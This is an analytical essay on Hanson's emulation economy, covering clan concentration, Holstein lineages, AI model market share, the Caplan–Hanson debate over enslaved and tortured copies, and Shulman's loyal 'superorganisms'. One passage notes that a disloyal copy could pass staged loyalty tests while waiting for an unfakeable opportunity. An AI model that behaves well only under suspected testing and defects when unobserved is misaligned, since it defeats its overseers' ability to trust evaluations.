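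Tweaks might also let a clan spread further. If a tweak made Ana 15 percent better at contracts, she could overtake a specialist who was 13 percent ahead. But the specialist's owner could apply the same tweak. Tweaks reduce the number of originals only if they help weaker minds proportionally more than strong ones. Hanson expects the stock of useful tweaks to grow slowly after an initial burst, perhaps without adding much value.

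### How many clans a job would keep

Training favours a single clan when the job is rare. In the earlier example, it added 10 cents to each hour's cost for a clan with a thousand copies. If three equal clans shared those thousand jobs, each would spread its own training cost over a third as many copies, so an hour would cost $1.30 instead of $1.10. To justify the difference, buyers would have to value the variety at 18 percent of the single-clan price.

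Few jobs would be this rare, though. The book describes many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions. A billion workers spread evenly over a thousand occupations would put a million in each. Training would then add a fraction of a cent to the hourly cost of a worker, even if ten clans shared the job. Employers would therefore have a reason to prefer large clans, because each is trained once and copied many times, but hardly any reason to prefer a single clan for each job.

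The remaining cost of variety comes from differences in talent, which are small near the top. On Hanson's figures, the tenth-best person in the world is only about 10 percent less productive than the best. An insurer that gave Ben a tenth of its claims would raise its total bill by about half a percent, but it would have another supplier if Ana's clan raised its price. A buyer that split its work equally among the ten best clans would pay about 7 percent more than if it hired only Ana's. Some buyers would think that worthwhile if a mistake made by every copy of Ana at once could ruin them, but competitors who relied on Ana alone would be cheaper in every year without such a mistake.

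Governments could make the economy draw on more originals by limiting the number of copies of each. A law that held each clan to 1 percent of the workforce would guarantee an effective number of at least 100 clans, about three times the effective number in an economy of a thousand clans whose sizes followed an exponent of one.

### Two lines of bulls

Dairy farming has already gone through something like this. A bull once fathered calves only on farms within reach. With artificial insemination and frozen semen, a popular bull can now father calves on thousands of farms, even long after his death, so a farmer who wants the best bull can nearly always use his semen.

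*A limited number of Y chromosome lineages* traced the male-line ancestry of 62,897 North American Holstein bulls born between 1950 and 2013. In the 2010s, 51 percent descended from a bull named Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation and 49 percent from Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, so the effective number of male lines is almost exactly two. A third bull, Penstate Ivanhoe Star, accounted for 0.16 percent, although Hoard's Dairyman put his share at more than 10 percent as recently as the 1990s.

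The cows are closely related as well. According to Undark's *From Two Bulls, 9 Million Dairy Cows* (2019), American Holsteins have an effective population size below 50, meaning that the breed loses genetic variety as fast as an idealised, randomly mating herd of fewer than 50.

Breeders selected mainly for milk, and the average American dairy cow now gives more than twice as much as she did in the 1960s, though better feeding and management also contributed. But the selection harmed fertility. Chief had 16,000 daughters and more than two million great-granddaughters, and he passed on a mutation that kills a calf before birth when it inherits a copy from both parents. UC Davis reported that this had caused an estimated half a million spontaneous abortions worldwide. Researchers found the mutation only decades later, after sequencing his whole genome, and farmers can now test for it.

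This could happen without any farmer being careless, because each one got the full benefit of a popular bull's daughters, while the risk from using him everywhere fell on the whole breed. An employer choosing Ana would be in the same position, which is a reason to doubt that fear of a shared failure would keep many clans in work.

Male lines exaggerate how much the breed has narrowed, because they follow only the Y chromosome, and a calf takes half its genes from its mother. Chief founded nearly half the male lines, but his chromosomes make up almost 14 percent of the breed's genome. Chad Dechow, a Penn State geneticist who has studied the lost lines, told Iowa PBS's *Scientists Encourage Greater Genetic Diversity in Livestock* that the loss was "not quite as alarming as it first sounds", though inbreeding has risen. A breed with two male lines still has millions of genetically different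 cows, but an occupation with two clans would have only two kinds of mind in it, because everything in a copy of Ana comes from Ana.

Holsteins are also bred for only one job, producing milk. They show how far selection can reduce the number of lines within one occupation, and they are consistent with the two or three clans per job in the illustration, but they can't show how many occupations would have different winners. A male line that dies out is also hard to replace, whereas anyone with a scanner could start a new clan. In *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020) used gene bank samples to recover lost lines, but breeding their variety back into modern herds would be slow and might not work. A stored scan would restart a whole person, who would lack only the skills that had changed since the scan.

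### Language models

Language models are already workers that companies train once and copy without limit. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, reports that it sent 26.5 percent of text requests to DeepSeek's models in the week beginning 19 October 2026. The three leading companies together handled 65 percent. Requests were about as concentrated as if six companies had equal shares. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 29 percent of the tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure usage, that went through the ten most used models.

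Hanson expects roughly that concentration within a single occupation, but developers use the same handful of models for programming, translation and customer service. If people were as versatile as language models, the economy would need far fewer than 300 originals.

These leaders don't last long. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data to 15 September, ranked GPT-5.6 Luna first. By late October, it and five other models had dropped out of the top ten, and the new leader was a model that had not existed in September. But six of the seven companies in the September top ten were still there. They had mostly replaced their own models, as when GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna.

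OpenRouter's figures leave out requests that customers send directly to the companies, which is how many large firms use these models. The rankings are also based on tokens rather than spending, which favors free and very cheap models. Gülen (2026) reported that the three most used models on the service in February all came from Chinese laboratories, but this may not hold for the market as a whole.

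Price explains much of the variety that remains among AI models. Developers give easy work to small, cheap models and hard work to large, expensive ones, so both stay in use. Two emulations running at the same speed would need about the same hardware, so a less able emulation would be no cheaper to run than a brilliant one, and price would be no reason to keep it.

Turnover among the leading clans would probably slow as well. A company that falls behind in language models can train a better one within months, but the owner of a clan that falls behind would have to find a better person and pay for another scan. Once employers had searched most of the living candidates for a job, improvements would be rare and small, and the clans leading then could keep their places for a very long time.

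## Which people employers would choose to copy

Most of the minds in the economy would be copies of the people who founded the leading clans, so it matters whom employers would choose. Hanson expects employers to copy driven, capable people who remain recognisably human. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, expects them to copy the most obedient people they can find and keep the copies as slaves. Both assume that employers want the most output for their money.

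### The productive personality

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the typical emulation to be smart, conscientious, persistent, agreeable, outgoing, calm, an early riser, married and religious. It would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. He based these traits on research into which characteristics are associated with high productivity in today's jobs, and he says in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he used dozens of articles.

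Later research supports some items on the list better than others. Conscientiousness is one of the five scales on which psychologists usually describe personality. *A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) pooled 92 meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many earlier studies. Conscientiousness was associated with better results on 98 percent of 175 work-related measures, but the average correlation was only 0.20. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett and colleagues, 2022) put the correlation with job performance at 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for tests of general mental ability.

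Correlations this weak would still shape the group at the top, but there would be many exceptions. Suppose that performance and conscientiousness are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.2. The best performer among 10 billion people would then, on average, be more conscientious than about 90 percent of the population. But about one in ten of these top performers would be less conscientious than the median person, or about 30 of 300 originals. Perhaps one in fifty would be below the median in mental ability. Hanson's profile therefore describes an average, and a few of the most copied people could be brilliant but disorganised.

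Wilmot and Ones also found that conscientiousness matters less in highly complex jobs than in simpler ones. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, because machines would do the simple work, so the conscientiousness he includes in his profile may matter less in his economy than in ours.

Agreeableness is harder to assess. *Agreeableness and its consequences* (Wilmot and Ones, 2022) pooled 142 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.16 between agreeableness and desirable outcomes, many of which have more to do with getting along with people than with output. But *The Big Five personality traits and earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2023), which combined studies of pay, found that agreeable people earn slightly less. It also found that earnings fall with neuroticism and rise with conscientiousness, extraversion and openness.

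Agreeable people generally do no worse at work, so their lower pay seems more likely to come from a dislike of haggling than from poor performance. That would make them a bargain for employers to copy. If they earned less because they did worse work, employers would avoid copying them.

The case for married workers is weaker. *Singles Differ in Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction Compared to Partnered People*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reported on a survey of more than 77,000 Europeans over 50, in which lifelong singles were less conscientious, less extraverted and less open to experience than people with partners. This fits Hanson's list, but it may be that conscientious people are more likely to marry. In that case, an employer who could measure conscientiousness would have no reason to ask about marriage. A married worker could also cost more, because the employer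 might have to run a copy of the spouse as well, though Hanson suggests that partners could run at different speeds.

Age alone might explain part of the profile. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of people with 50 or more years of experience, and he notes that people become more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic with age.

Employers wouldn't need to recruit by any of these traits. They could give a copy of every scanned candidate a week's trial and keep whichever did the most work. This list of traits is only a guess about who would win, and it doesn't cover who would agree to take part.

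### Who would agree to it

An original has to be willing to let other people like her exist and work for little more than the cost of their computers. Hanson told Paula Klein of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most copies would also have to be willing to end or retire after a few hours. He expects emulations to think of such a copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as someone who dies.

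Only some people could take that view. Ana's claims would cost 30 cents each instead of 10 if her copies insisted on rest, so employers would save a lot by finding someone slower who is willing to work without it.

The table shows how much slower, assuming that willingness is unrelated to talent, that talent varies among 10 billion people as much as Hanson estimates, and that a computer costs $1 an hour.

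| Share of people willing to work through short-lived copies | Claims per hour checked by the best of them | Cost of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 10 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 8.4 | 12 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.9 | 15 cents |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 18 cents |

Even if only one person in a million were willing to work as short-lived copies, the best of those 10,000 people would cost much less than Ana with her rest. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. At a factor of two, Ana would cost 20 cents a claim, and someone with slightly more than half her skill would be cheaper. So an unusual attitude to one's own survival could do more to get a person copied than unusual ability.

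Employers could end up with workers who agree to this arrangement without forcing anyone. Some short-lived copies would refuse to stop at the end of a shift, and their owners would lose money and make no more copies of those people. After a few rounds, nearly all emulations would be copies of people who agree to stop, whether or not the arrangement was good for them. Their agreement would be sincere, but it would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair, because employers would have stopped copying the people who objected.

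### The first people scanned

The earliest originals would have to accept that scanning would destroy their brains. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson expects the first to be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, and the next to be "the most promising young children". Children would be scanned because brains become inflexible with experience. An emulation can work for perhaps a few centuries of its own time before younger ones outcompete it, so one that starts young has more time to learn and make money. Hanson told Horgan that he was already too old to found a successful clan.

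He describes all these people as volunteers, but a small child can't volunteer for destructive scanning, so the parents would decide. An adult at the peak of a career could volunteer, but would have much more to lose than someone with weeks to live. A 45-year-old surgeon, for example, might give up forty years of biological life. The first volunteers would therefore probably include many dying people, along with people who were confident that they would wake up as the emulation, and neither group is likely to include the world's best surgeon.

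Money might persuade some of the others. If an original's family were paid one cent for each hour a copy worked, a billion copies would bring the family $10 million an hour. But nobody could be sure beforehand that they would found a successful clan, and most of the people scanned would not found one.

Hanson expects the first people scanned to have an advantage over later ones, and employers would tend to stay with clans they already knew, so the unusual traits of these early volunteers could persist. The pool of volunteers would widen if researchers found a way to scan a living brain without harming it.

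### Caplan's case for slaves

Caplan read the book in 2016 and objected that Hanson had misjudged whom employers would pick. If employers could choose anyone, he asked on Econlib, why wouldn't they choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who were content to serve without complaint? In a later post, Caplan set out his reasons for expecting a large majority of emulations to be slaves in effect, with little human personality:

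1. Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would the law. Human sympathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another.
2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, owners would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. The only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is that owners don't know what the workers can really do. This is especially true if the owners have picked docile people.
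4. Copying gives owners that knowledge cheaply. They can run a few dozen copies that must excel or die, see what the copies achieve, and punish any later copy that does less.
5. Human control would last, because owners would breed emulations for docility as farmers breed livestock. Treating emulations well would also cost more and more as their numbers grew.

The fourth step contains the most original part of the argument. An owner who threatens human slaves has to set a quota without knowing what each can manage. Caplan points out in another post on Econlib that if an owner promised to execute everyone below the 90th percentile, he would have to kill nine workers in ten. An owner of Ana's copies could set the quota by experiment. If frightened copies of Ana check 12 claims an hour, any copy that checks 9 is probably slacking, because it has the same abilities as the others.

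Caplan's example of terror working on a difficult task is the Soviet atomic bomb, whose scientists feared execution if they failed, and who finished quickly. The example doesn't isolate the effect of terror as well as he suggests, because Stalin also gave the leading scientists houses, cars and prizes, and spies had supplied much of the American design.

Docile slaves would be cheaper, since owners would spend less on frightening them. Caplan noted on Econlib that American slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he expects emulation to get the same result faster. A reader of Hanson's post on slavery described how an owner could raise one emulation under harsh punishment, copy it many times and then only pretend that the punishment would continue. This would spread the cost of breaking one person, like the cost of training one, over a million copies.

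Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a very good outcome, in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that if the first scans destroyed the brain, then either the first people scanned saw emulations as human and expected decent treatment, or somebody killed them against their will. This is a good reason to think the first people scanned would trust those scanning them, but it doesn't show that their trust would be justified. Someone who later bought the file, for example, would not have promised them anything. Hanson also concedes that the number of people willing to be slaves hardly matters, because copies of a single productive slave could fill every job that suits slavery.

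His argument about profit is better. Once wages have fallen to hardware cost, an owner who took everything a copy earned would gain nothing. Caplan says that owners would gain a lot if workers couldn't quit, and this is true while wages are high. At $3 a claim, the owner of an enslaved Ana would keep $29 an hour. Slavery would be most tempting at the start, when most governments would still forbid it, as they do now. Later it would pay only if slaves produced more than free workers or cost less to manage.

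Hanson argues that the best evidence on output is the most productive people alive today or known from history. He said that none of those he knows is remotely "robot-like", and asked Caplan to name any who were. He added that he had never read a claim that robot-like workers, or tortured slaves, were the most productive in modern jobs. Caplan answered that this research covers only workers who are free to leave. The objection is fair, because those workers would quit if their employer tortured them, but Caplan's only evidence of his own is the Soviet scientists.

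Hanson also looked for research on docility. Personality researchers group it with being submissive and dependent, and it is associated with high neuroticism, agreeableness and low openness. Of these, only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs. He found no data on docility among slaves, but his own summary of slave prices in the American South includes some indirect evidence. Buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, and less for one whose owner had chosen to sell. Both facts suggest buyers would pay to avoid trouble.

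Caplan's owners would give up only so much talent for docility. If one person in a hundred were docile enough for them, the best of that group would check about 8.4 claims an hour, compared with Ana's 10. Choosing that person over Ana would make sense only if it saved more than 19 cents in supervision for every $1 of hardware. Copies that end their shift willingly save far more than that, so employers would give up much more talent for someone content with short-lived copies than for someone who obeys without question.

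In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that docility could outweigh other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case slaves would be a bad investment compared with free workers. If owners avoided rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, they would get workers who were poor at taking the initiative or persuading others. Caplan could answer that owners would copy someone who was both docile and very creative. Ten billion people probably include a few, but the narrower the requirement, the more talent an employer has to give up.

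### Five random pages

Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that most other questions depend on which people employers would copy, so forecasters need to answer this one first, and that no standard academic theory does so. If employers copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, he wrote, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson thought docility mattered little for most of the book and challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

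In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan quoted 23 passages from the book's three parts on economics, organisation and sociology, commented on each, and ended up inclined to call the book "only 80% wrong". Hanson recounted and left out four passages: two that he thought Caplan had misread, one that Caplan hadn't judged, and one where they differed only over a word. Caplan had accepted 7 of the other 19, so by Hanson's count he considered the book 63 percent wrong. Six of the 12 disagreements came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. Without that belief, Hanson said, the figure would be 31 percent.

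The robot-like workers account for some large disagreements. Caplan expected emulations to be upset only by failing their owners and saw no reason for them to form clans. But two of the six disagreements that Hanson kept also depend on slavery, since Caplan's emulations own nothing and humans hold all the wealth. Excluding those two as well, they differed on only 4 of 19 passages, or 21 percent. Caplan and Hanson agree about most of the book's economics but disagree about who does the work, which supports Caplan's claim that the choice of people is crucial.

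These percentages show how often Caplan agreed with Hanson's claims about a hypothetical economy in five pages of the book, not how accurate the book is. Hanson counted about 35 claims on those pages. If Caplan didn't disagree with any of the dozen he left out, his rate of disagreement would drop to about 40 percent.

### Work that needs effort and work that needs care

The history of slavery helps show where each man is more likely to be right. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) divides work by whether it mainly needs effort or care. Rowing a galley needs effort. An overseer can see who is slacking, and pain makes people pull harder. Looking after a vineyard or keeping accounts needs care, and a frightened or resentful worker does it badly, often in ways nobody notices until later. Owners therefore did better by offering ordinary rewards for careful work,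 including a chance to buy freedom. Fenoaltea used this difference to explain how owners treated slaves in antiquity and the Americas, and which slaves they freed.

Lorenzo (2015), in *serfdom versus slavery*, applies the same distinction to mining, cotton and sugar, which all relied heavily on forced labour and involved unpleasant work that was easy to supervise. Work that needed more attention tended to be done by serfs, peasants who were tied to an estate but worked partly for themselves.

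Hanson uses the same history to distinguish full control, in which owners force particular actions through pain, from mixed control, in which slaves make many of their own decisions and keep some of what they earn. Owners used mixed control more for complex jobs and for slaves who could easily escape or do damage. He thinks most jobs in an emulation economy would be complex, and that having a debt to repay would motivate workers as well as slavery could.

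Hanson also wrote that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), Bradley Hansen pointed out that the Southern share ranged from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson had suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why owners did not let slaves borrow to buy their freedom. Hansen replied that historians have described well-developed credit markets serving the slave trade. So slavery could dominate a region whose main crops suited it, even when alternatives were available.

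Caplan thinks instead that owners treated skilled slaves more mildly because they could not tell how much an artisan was able to produce. If he is right, terror would spread to skilled work under emulation, because owners could get that information by testing copies. If fear itself makes people careless, better information would not help. An owner could settle the question quickly by running one copy of Ana under threat and another with the promise of a bonus, then comparing their work on the same thousand claims.

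Hanson doubted that torture would make the best people more productive in the long run, but long-run productivity doesn't matter for a copy that exists for only eight hours. An owner could terrify it, delete it and start the next day with a fresh copy that remembered nothing, so exhaustion and trauma would not build up. However, threatening to kill a copy would have little effect if it already expected to be deleted that evening, so the owner could only threaten it with pain.

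Claims checking falls between the two kinds of work. An insurer can count the claims Ana gets through, but may not find out for months that she approved a fraudulent one. An owner could slip in fake claims with known answers and catch careless copies at once. Such tests would make it possible to supervise some careful work, extending the range of jobs in which Caplan's methods could be profitable. They would be much less useful with a novelist or the head of a firm, because nobody has the right answers to compare their work with.

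### Watching workers who think a thousand times faster

In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that if a human owner checks once a day on workers who think about a thousand times faster than he does, three or four years pass for them between visits. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, a setting where slavery has not worked well. The fastest managers would do thousands of years of work between inspections. McCluskey expected a firm under close human control to change too slowly to compete with one whose managers could act on their own.

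Caplan had compared human owners to chief executives, who run firms without following every detail. The owner could put emulated overseers in charge, and Caplan says that Southern planters chose theirs for their lack of sympathy. But McCluskey expected emulated managers to sympathize with their workers as human managers do, and the owner could not watch the overseers more closely than the workers. The owner would have to rely on picking loyal people and testing them beforehand.

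The employer could also slow the workers down. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so Ana at human speed would use about a thousandth as much computing as Ana at a thousand times human speed, and each claim she checked would cost the same. This could work for jobs that nobody needs done quickly. A competitor with fast workers would still answer customers, design new products and train its next workers sooner.

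Caplan's slaves are most plausible in jobs with easily counted output, quickly visible mistakes and little time pressure. These jobs would also be the easiest to automate without emulations, so the sector would shrink over time. The remaining jobs would still need only one or two docile originals, who could have billions of copies while the other clans kept much more of their own will.

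## How copies of one person would hold together

An owner could hold docile copies together by giving orders, but members of a free clan would have to choose to cooperate. Hanson thinks they would. In the chapter summaries of his book, he expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans would therefore do much of what households, companies and unions now do separately, including raising money, paying for damage their members caused, bargaining over wages, buying goods together and taking part in politics.

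Suppose a copy of Ana approves a false insurance claim in return for a bribe. She may no longer exist by evening, but the insurer can sue her clan, which has money and will still exist next year. The clan also has a reputation to lose. If a million copies of Ana hold their price just under Ben's, each earns about 5 cents an hour above hardware cost. Together they earn $50,000 an hour, which the clan would lose if a scandal sent insurers to Ben.

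The copy who took the bribe would lose only her own 5 cents an hour. So although a shared reputation gives the clan a strong motive to watch its members, each member has little motive to behave. The price agreement has the same weakness, because any member can take work from the others by quietly charging less.

Hanson expects clans to take precautions to maintain trust among their members, which suggests that trust would not be automatic. Clans would keep members from arguing or competing, avoid direct meetings because members bond better without them, and put only one member in each social setting. A member could hear advice as a voice in her head, informed by what happened to similar copies. But she would spend her working days with people from other clans, and Hanson expects her to put most of her personal energy into identifying with her job and team.

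### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman thought copies could form a much closer union, which he compared to social insects and multicellular life in his Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Shulman thought such groups would be more productive than emulations who each wanted to stay alive.

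One is that nobody works equally well all day. Suppose Ana averages 10 claims an hour but checks 13 in her best hour. Her clan regularly saves copies of her, which Hanson thinks emulations could afford to do every five minutes of their own time, and selects the one saved at the start of that hour. Whenever claims arrive, the clan starts a new copy from the saved one, lets her work for an hour, deletes her and starts another. A claim then costs 7.7 cents instead of 10. As with copies that skip their rest, Ben could take her market if he agreed to work this way and she refused.

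Shulman thought this method might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, partly because the copies never sleep. For longer work, one copy could first learn the background. The clan could then save her again and start many copies from that state, each doing a small part of the job.

Being free to delete copies would also speed up training. A clan could teach thousands or millions of copies of Ana by different methods, keep the best performer to start the next round from, and delete the rest. It could also try changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs or surgery. Most would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some of these improvements would work only on Ana's mind, so Ben's clan couldn't use them. A large clan could also spread the cost of each experiment over more workers, so such training might leave an occupation with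 fewer clans than the two or three that price competition alone would allow.

Shulman's method for producing loyal workers relies on every copy starting from the same state. The clan would put copies of Ana through psychological tests and staged situations, observe their software as it ran, and then use only a state that had done well. If 1,000 copies all refuse a bribe, the clan can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would accept the same one. In a workforce of a million, up to about 3,000 could still accept it. If a million copies all refused, that limit would fall to about three workers, and the computing would cost only $1 million if each test took an hour.

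These tests don't show how copies would behave in situations that nobody thought to stage. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, so that anyone in an unusual situation suspects a test and behaves well. This would keep workers honest, but it would also make the tests less informative, because a disloyal copy could pass all of them while waiting for an opportunity too large to be faked.

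Even a loyal copy's values might change with experience. Members of a superorganism would therefore consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies from the tested state before their values drifted. The superorganism could repeat this indefinitely, with any number of copies who all wanted the same things.

Such groups would spread without anyone planning it, because emulations who insisted on staying alive would be outbid for computers, as Ben was by Ana. Shulman expected superorganisms to become the majority in any unregulated market. A government could ban them, but the resulting loss of growth would compound. If its economy doubled every five weeks and a rival's doubled every four, the ratio of the rival's economy to its own would rise about sixfold in a year.

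Shared aims would also help keep copies from escaping and undercutting their clan. A clan that has paid for expensive experiments recovers the money only if its members don't flood the market. Ordinary emulations would need courts to enforce that limit, and the temptation to make pirate copies would be greater than with any software today. Members of a superorganism would choose not to make extra copies because they wanted the clan to succeed.

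### Who would accept replacement

Shulman's argument requires people who will accept deletion so that another copy can take over. He described several kinds of people who might. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that it is enough for someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with you, through memories, intentions and character. They might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than a night of drinking that they can't remember, a comparison Shulman took from Hanson. Others might think deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier does, if another copy carried on their commitments. Someone who cares only about results might approve of any replacement who would do more good.

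Even a selfish original would have a reason to encourage this attitude in her copies. If Ana makes two copies and cares equally about both, she would want them to care about each other, because otherwise each copy might sacrifice the other's interests for the sake of its own.

Philosophers have been surveyed on a simpler version of the problem, in which a teletransporter destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, as Discover's *Who Are You?* reported, 36.1 percent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that you survive, and 31.1 percent the view that you die. In 2020, 35.2 percent chose survival and 40.1 percent death. The second survey covered a broader group and left out those who skipped the question, so the apparent shift toward death may not be real. *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) argues that there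 is no relevant difference between teletransportation and ordinary survival.

In 2020 philosophers also answered a question closer to the forecast, whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of those surveyed, 27.5 percent thought the person would survive and 54.2 percent thought the person would die.

An economy of copies needs very few originals, and people who volunteered for scanning would probably accept replacement more readily than the philosophers do, so these figures don't undermine the forecast.

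However, neither question describes what Shulman's workers would have to accept. The traveller who steps into the teletransporter loses no memories, and whoever steps out continues from that moment. An emulation deleted after an hour loses her memories of that hour, and the next worker is more like her sister than a continuation of her. Shulman acknowledged that the teletransporter case leaves out these "copy-siblings". Someone could easily believe they would survive the teletransporter and still refuse to be deleted after an hour's work.

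### What a reset would cost

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson first replied that a clan of brief copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. Copies who do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A copy that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in that task.

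Suppose a thousand copies of Ana each spend a year on a different type of insurance claim. One becomes an expert on hail, another on shipwrecks, and nobody can merge them into one mind. One copy could learn all thousand subjects, but that would take her a thousand years, and Hanson expects that within a few centuries a mind becomes too inflexible to compete.

A clan using Shulman's method could meet part of this objection. It could keep a separate saved state for each speciality. It could also let one hail expert keep her memories, while retesting her loyalty every month, and start all new hail experts from her. It would then lose only what the other hail experts had learned and not written down. That might be very little in claims checking. It would matter more in research, where the clan would also lose variety in how its members think.

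The clan can't avoid this loss when it resets a copy, because a reset restores the whole mind. Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that every copy could easily share. He doubted that values could be separated so cleanly from the rest of a mind, and thought the values of a large system's parts might also drift as those parts adapted to local conditions. If engineers could separate values from skills, a clan could refresh Ana's loyalties every night without erasing her skills.

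Hanson's second objection is that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he expects that making them even more loyal would reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. This objection seems weaker. Human teams consist of people with different genes and different children, so evolution would have limited their loyalty even if loyalty had no effect on agility. The cells of a body share almost all their genes and cooperate far more closely. A clan would also be selecting among people who already exist, some of whom may be both loyal and mentally agile.

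Hanson also thought that contracts and property rights could deliver most of the gains. Before a worker is copied, she and her clan can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when the copy can no longer pay for her computer. He compared this to the position of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough. Accepting such a deal requires a less unusual person than devotion to a superorganism does. Clans would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from stealing or enslaving their members, and applying the same rules among their own copies would cost little extra.

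Contracts would work well where somebody can check what happened. A court could find out whether Ana made more copies than she was allowed, or kept running after her agreed end. It would find it much harder to show that she had worked carelessly or sold a client's secrets, and shared loyalty would be most useful in those cases. So Hanson's contracts could replace much of what Shulman wanted, including deletion, but would do less to prevent hidden betrayal.

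Hanson pointed out that large systems rarely share values throughout. Parts of a single brain have more in common than members of a species, and members of a team or firm have more in common than citizens of a nation. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, since a million copies of Ana who want exactly the same thing still have to work out who checks which claim.

### Twins in the laboratory

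Identical twins are the closest thing to copies that researchers can study. They share their genes, but they have separate memories and have usually grown up together. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this game does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Members of a clan face the same choice when they have agreed on a price that each could gain by undercutting.

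The identical twins cooperated more often. That supports Hanson's view that clan members would trust one another, but a game played by 96 pairs is weak evidence of how millions of workers would behave when their jobs depend on the outcome. Similarity doesn't always increase cooperation. *Meeting one's twin* (Segal, Hershberger and Arad, 2003) describes a 1998 experiment by Loh and Elliott in which identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins when equal rewards were uncertain, but less when they were certain. Some identical pairs may have no settled leader and compete when the outcome is sure to be even. This is a reason to take seriously Hanson's advice that clans should keep their members from competing.

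Most clan members would never have lived together, so twins raised apart make a better comparison. Segal, Hershberger and Arad reviewed earlier studies of 76 reunited identical pairs. Forty pairs had become close, 14 had not, and 22 were hard to judge. In their own sample, identical twins had typically parted as babies and spent an average of 36 years apart before meeting. They felt closer to each other than reunited fraternal twins did, and reunited twins generally felt closer to each other than to the siblings they had grown up with. How much contact they had had since meeting made little difference to how close they felt.

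About a quarter of the clear cases in the earlier studies were not close, and a clan founded by someone who would not be close to their copies might do badly. But an employer could easily check by making ten copies of a candidate and seeing whether they got on. Hanson expects selection to favour people who are good at governing copies of themselves.

Identical twins are also better at coordinating without talking. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* tested children aged 7 to 13, in 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. The children answered questions first on their own, then while trying to match their partner's answers. Identical twins agreed most. *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination* (Niculae, Segal and Marelich, 2020) used requests such as naming a book, and identical twins again did better than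 fraternal twins.

Copies should cooperate better than twins, at least initially, because they also share every memory up to the moment of copying. If two new copies of Ana played the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would know that the other was reasoning from the same starting point and would very probably make the same choice. Neither could expect to gain by betraying the other, who would almost certainly betray her too. This reason to cooperate weakens as the copies' lives diverge.

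### How large a group

Copies running at a thousand times human speed would diverge quickly. Two copies of Ana who parted on 1 January would each have lived about 85 years by 1 February. One might have spent those years checking claims and the other drafting contracts. They would perhaps have little in common beyond their childhood and temperament.

The evidence supports close unity mainly among copies of the same trained worker. Hanson accepted this much of Shulman's argument. He expected that, at the efficient scale of training, all the workers in a given range of jobs would be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and he thought these copies would find it easier to coordinate. These groups could still be enormous. In an economy of a billion emulations, with three equal clans in each of a thousand occupations, a group would have about 330,000 members. With a trillion emulations, it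 would have about 330 million. Resets could keep its members nearly identical as long as the job didn't change.

A clan that worked in ten occupations would contain ten such groups, and they would need contracts as well as affection. If the lawyers prospered while the claims checkers ran up debts, the lawyers would want to stop sharing their income. Hanson briefly considers clans that fragment in this way. But the lawyers couldn't easily escape the clan's reputation, because employers would know that both groups began as the same person and might have the same faults. The lawyers would therefore have a reason to help pay for supervision in the other groups even after they stopped sharing their income.

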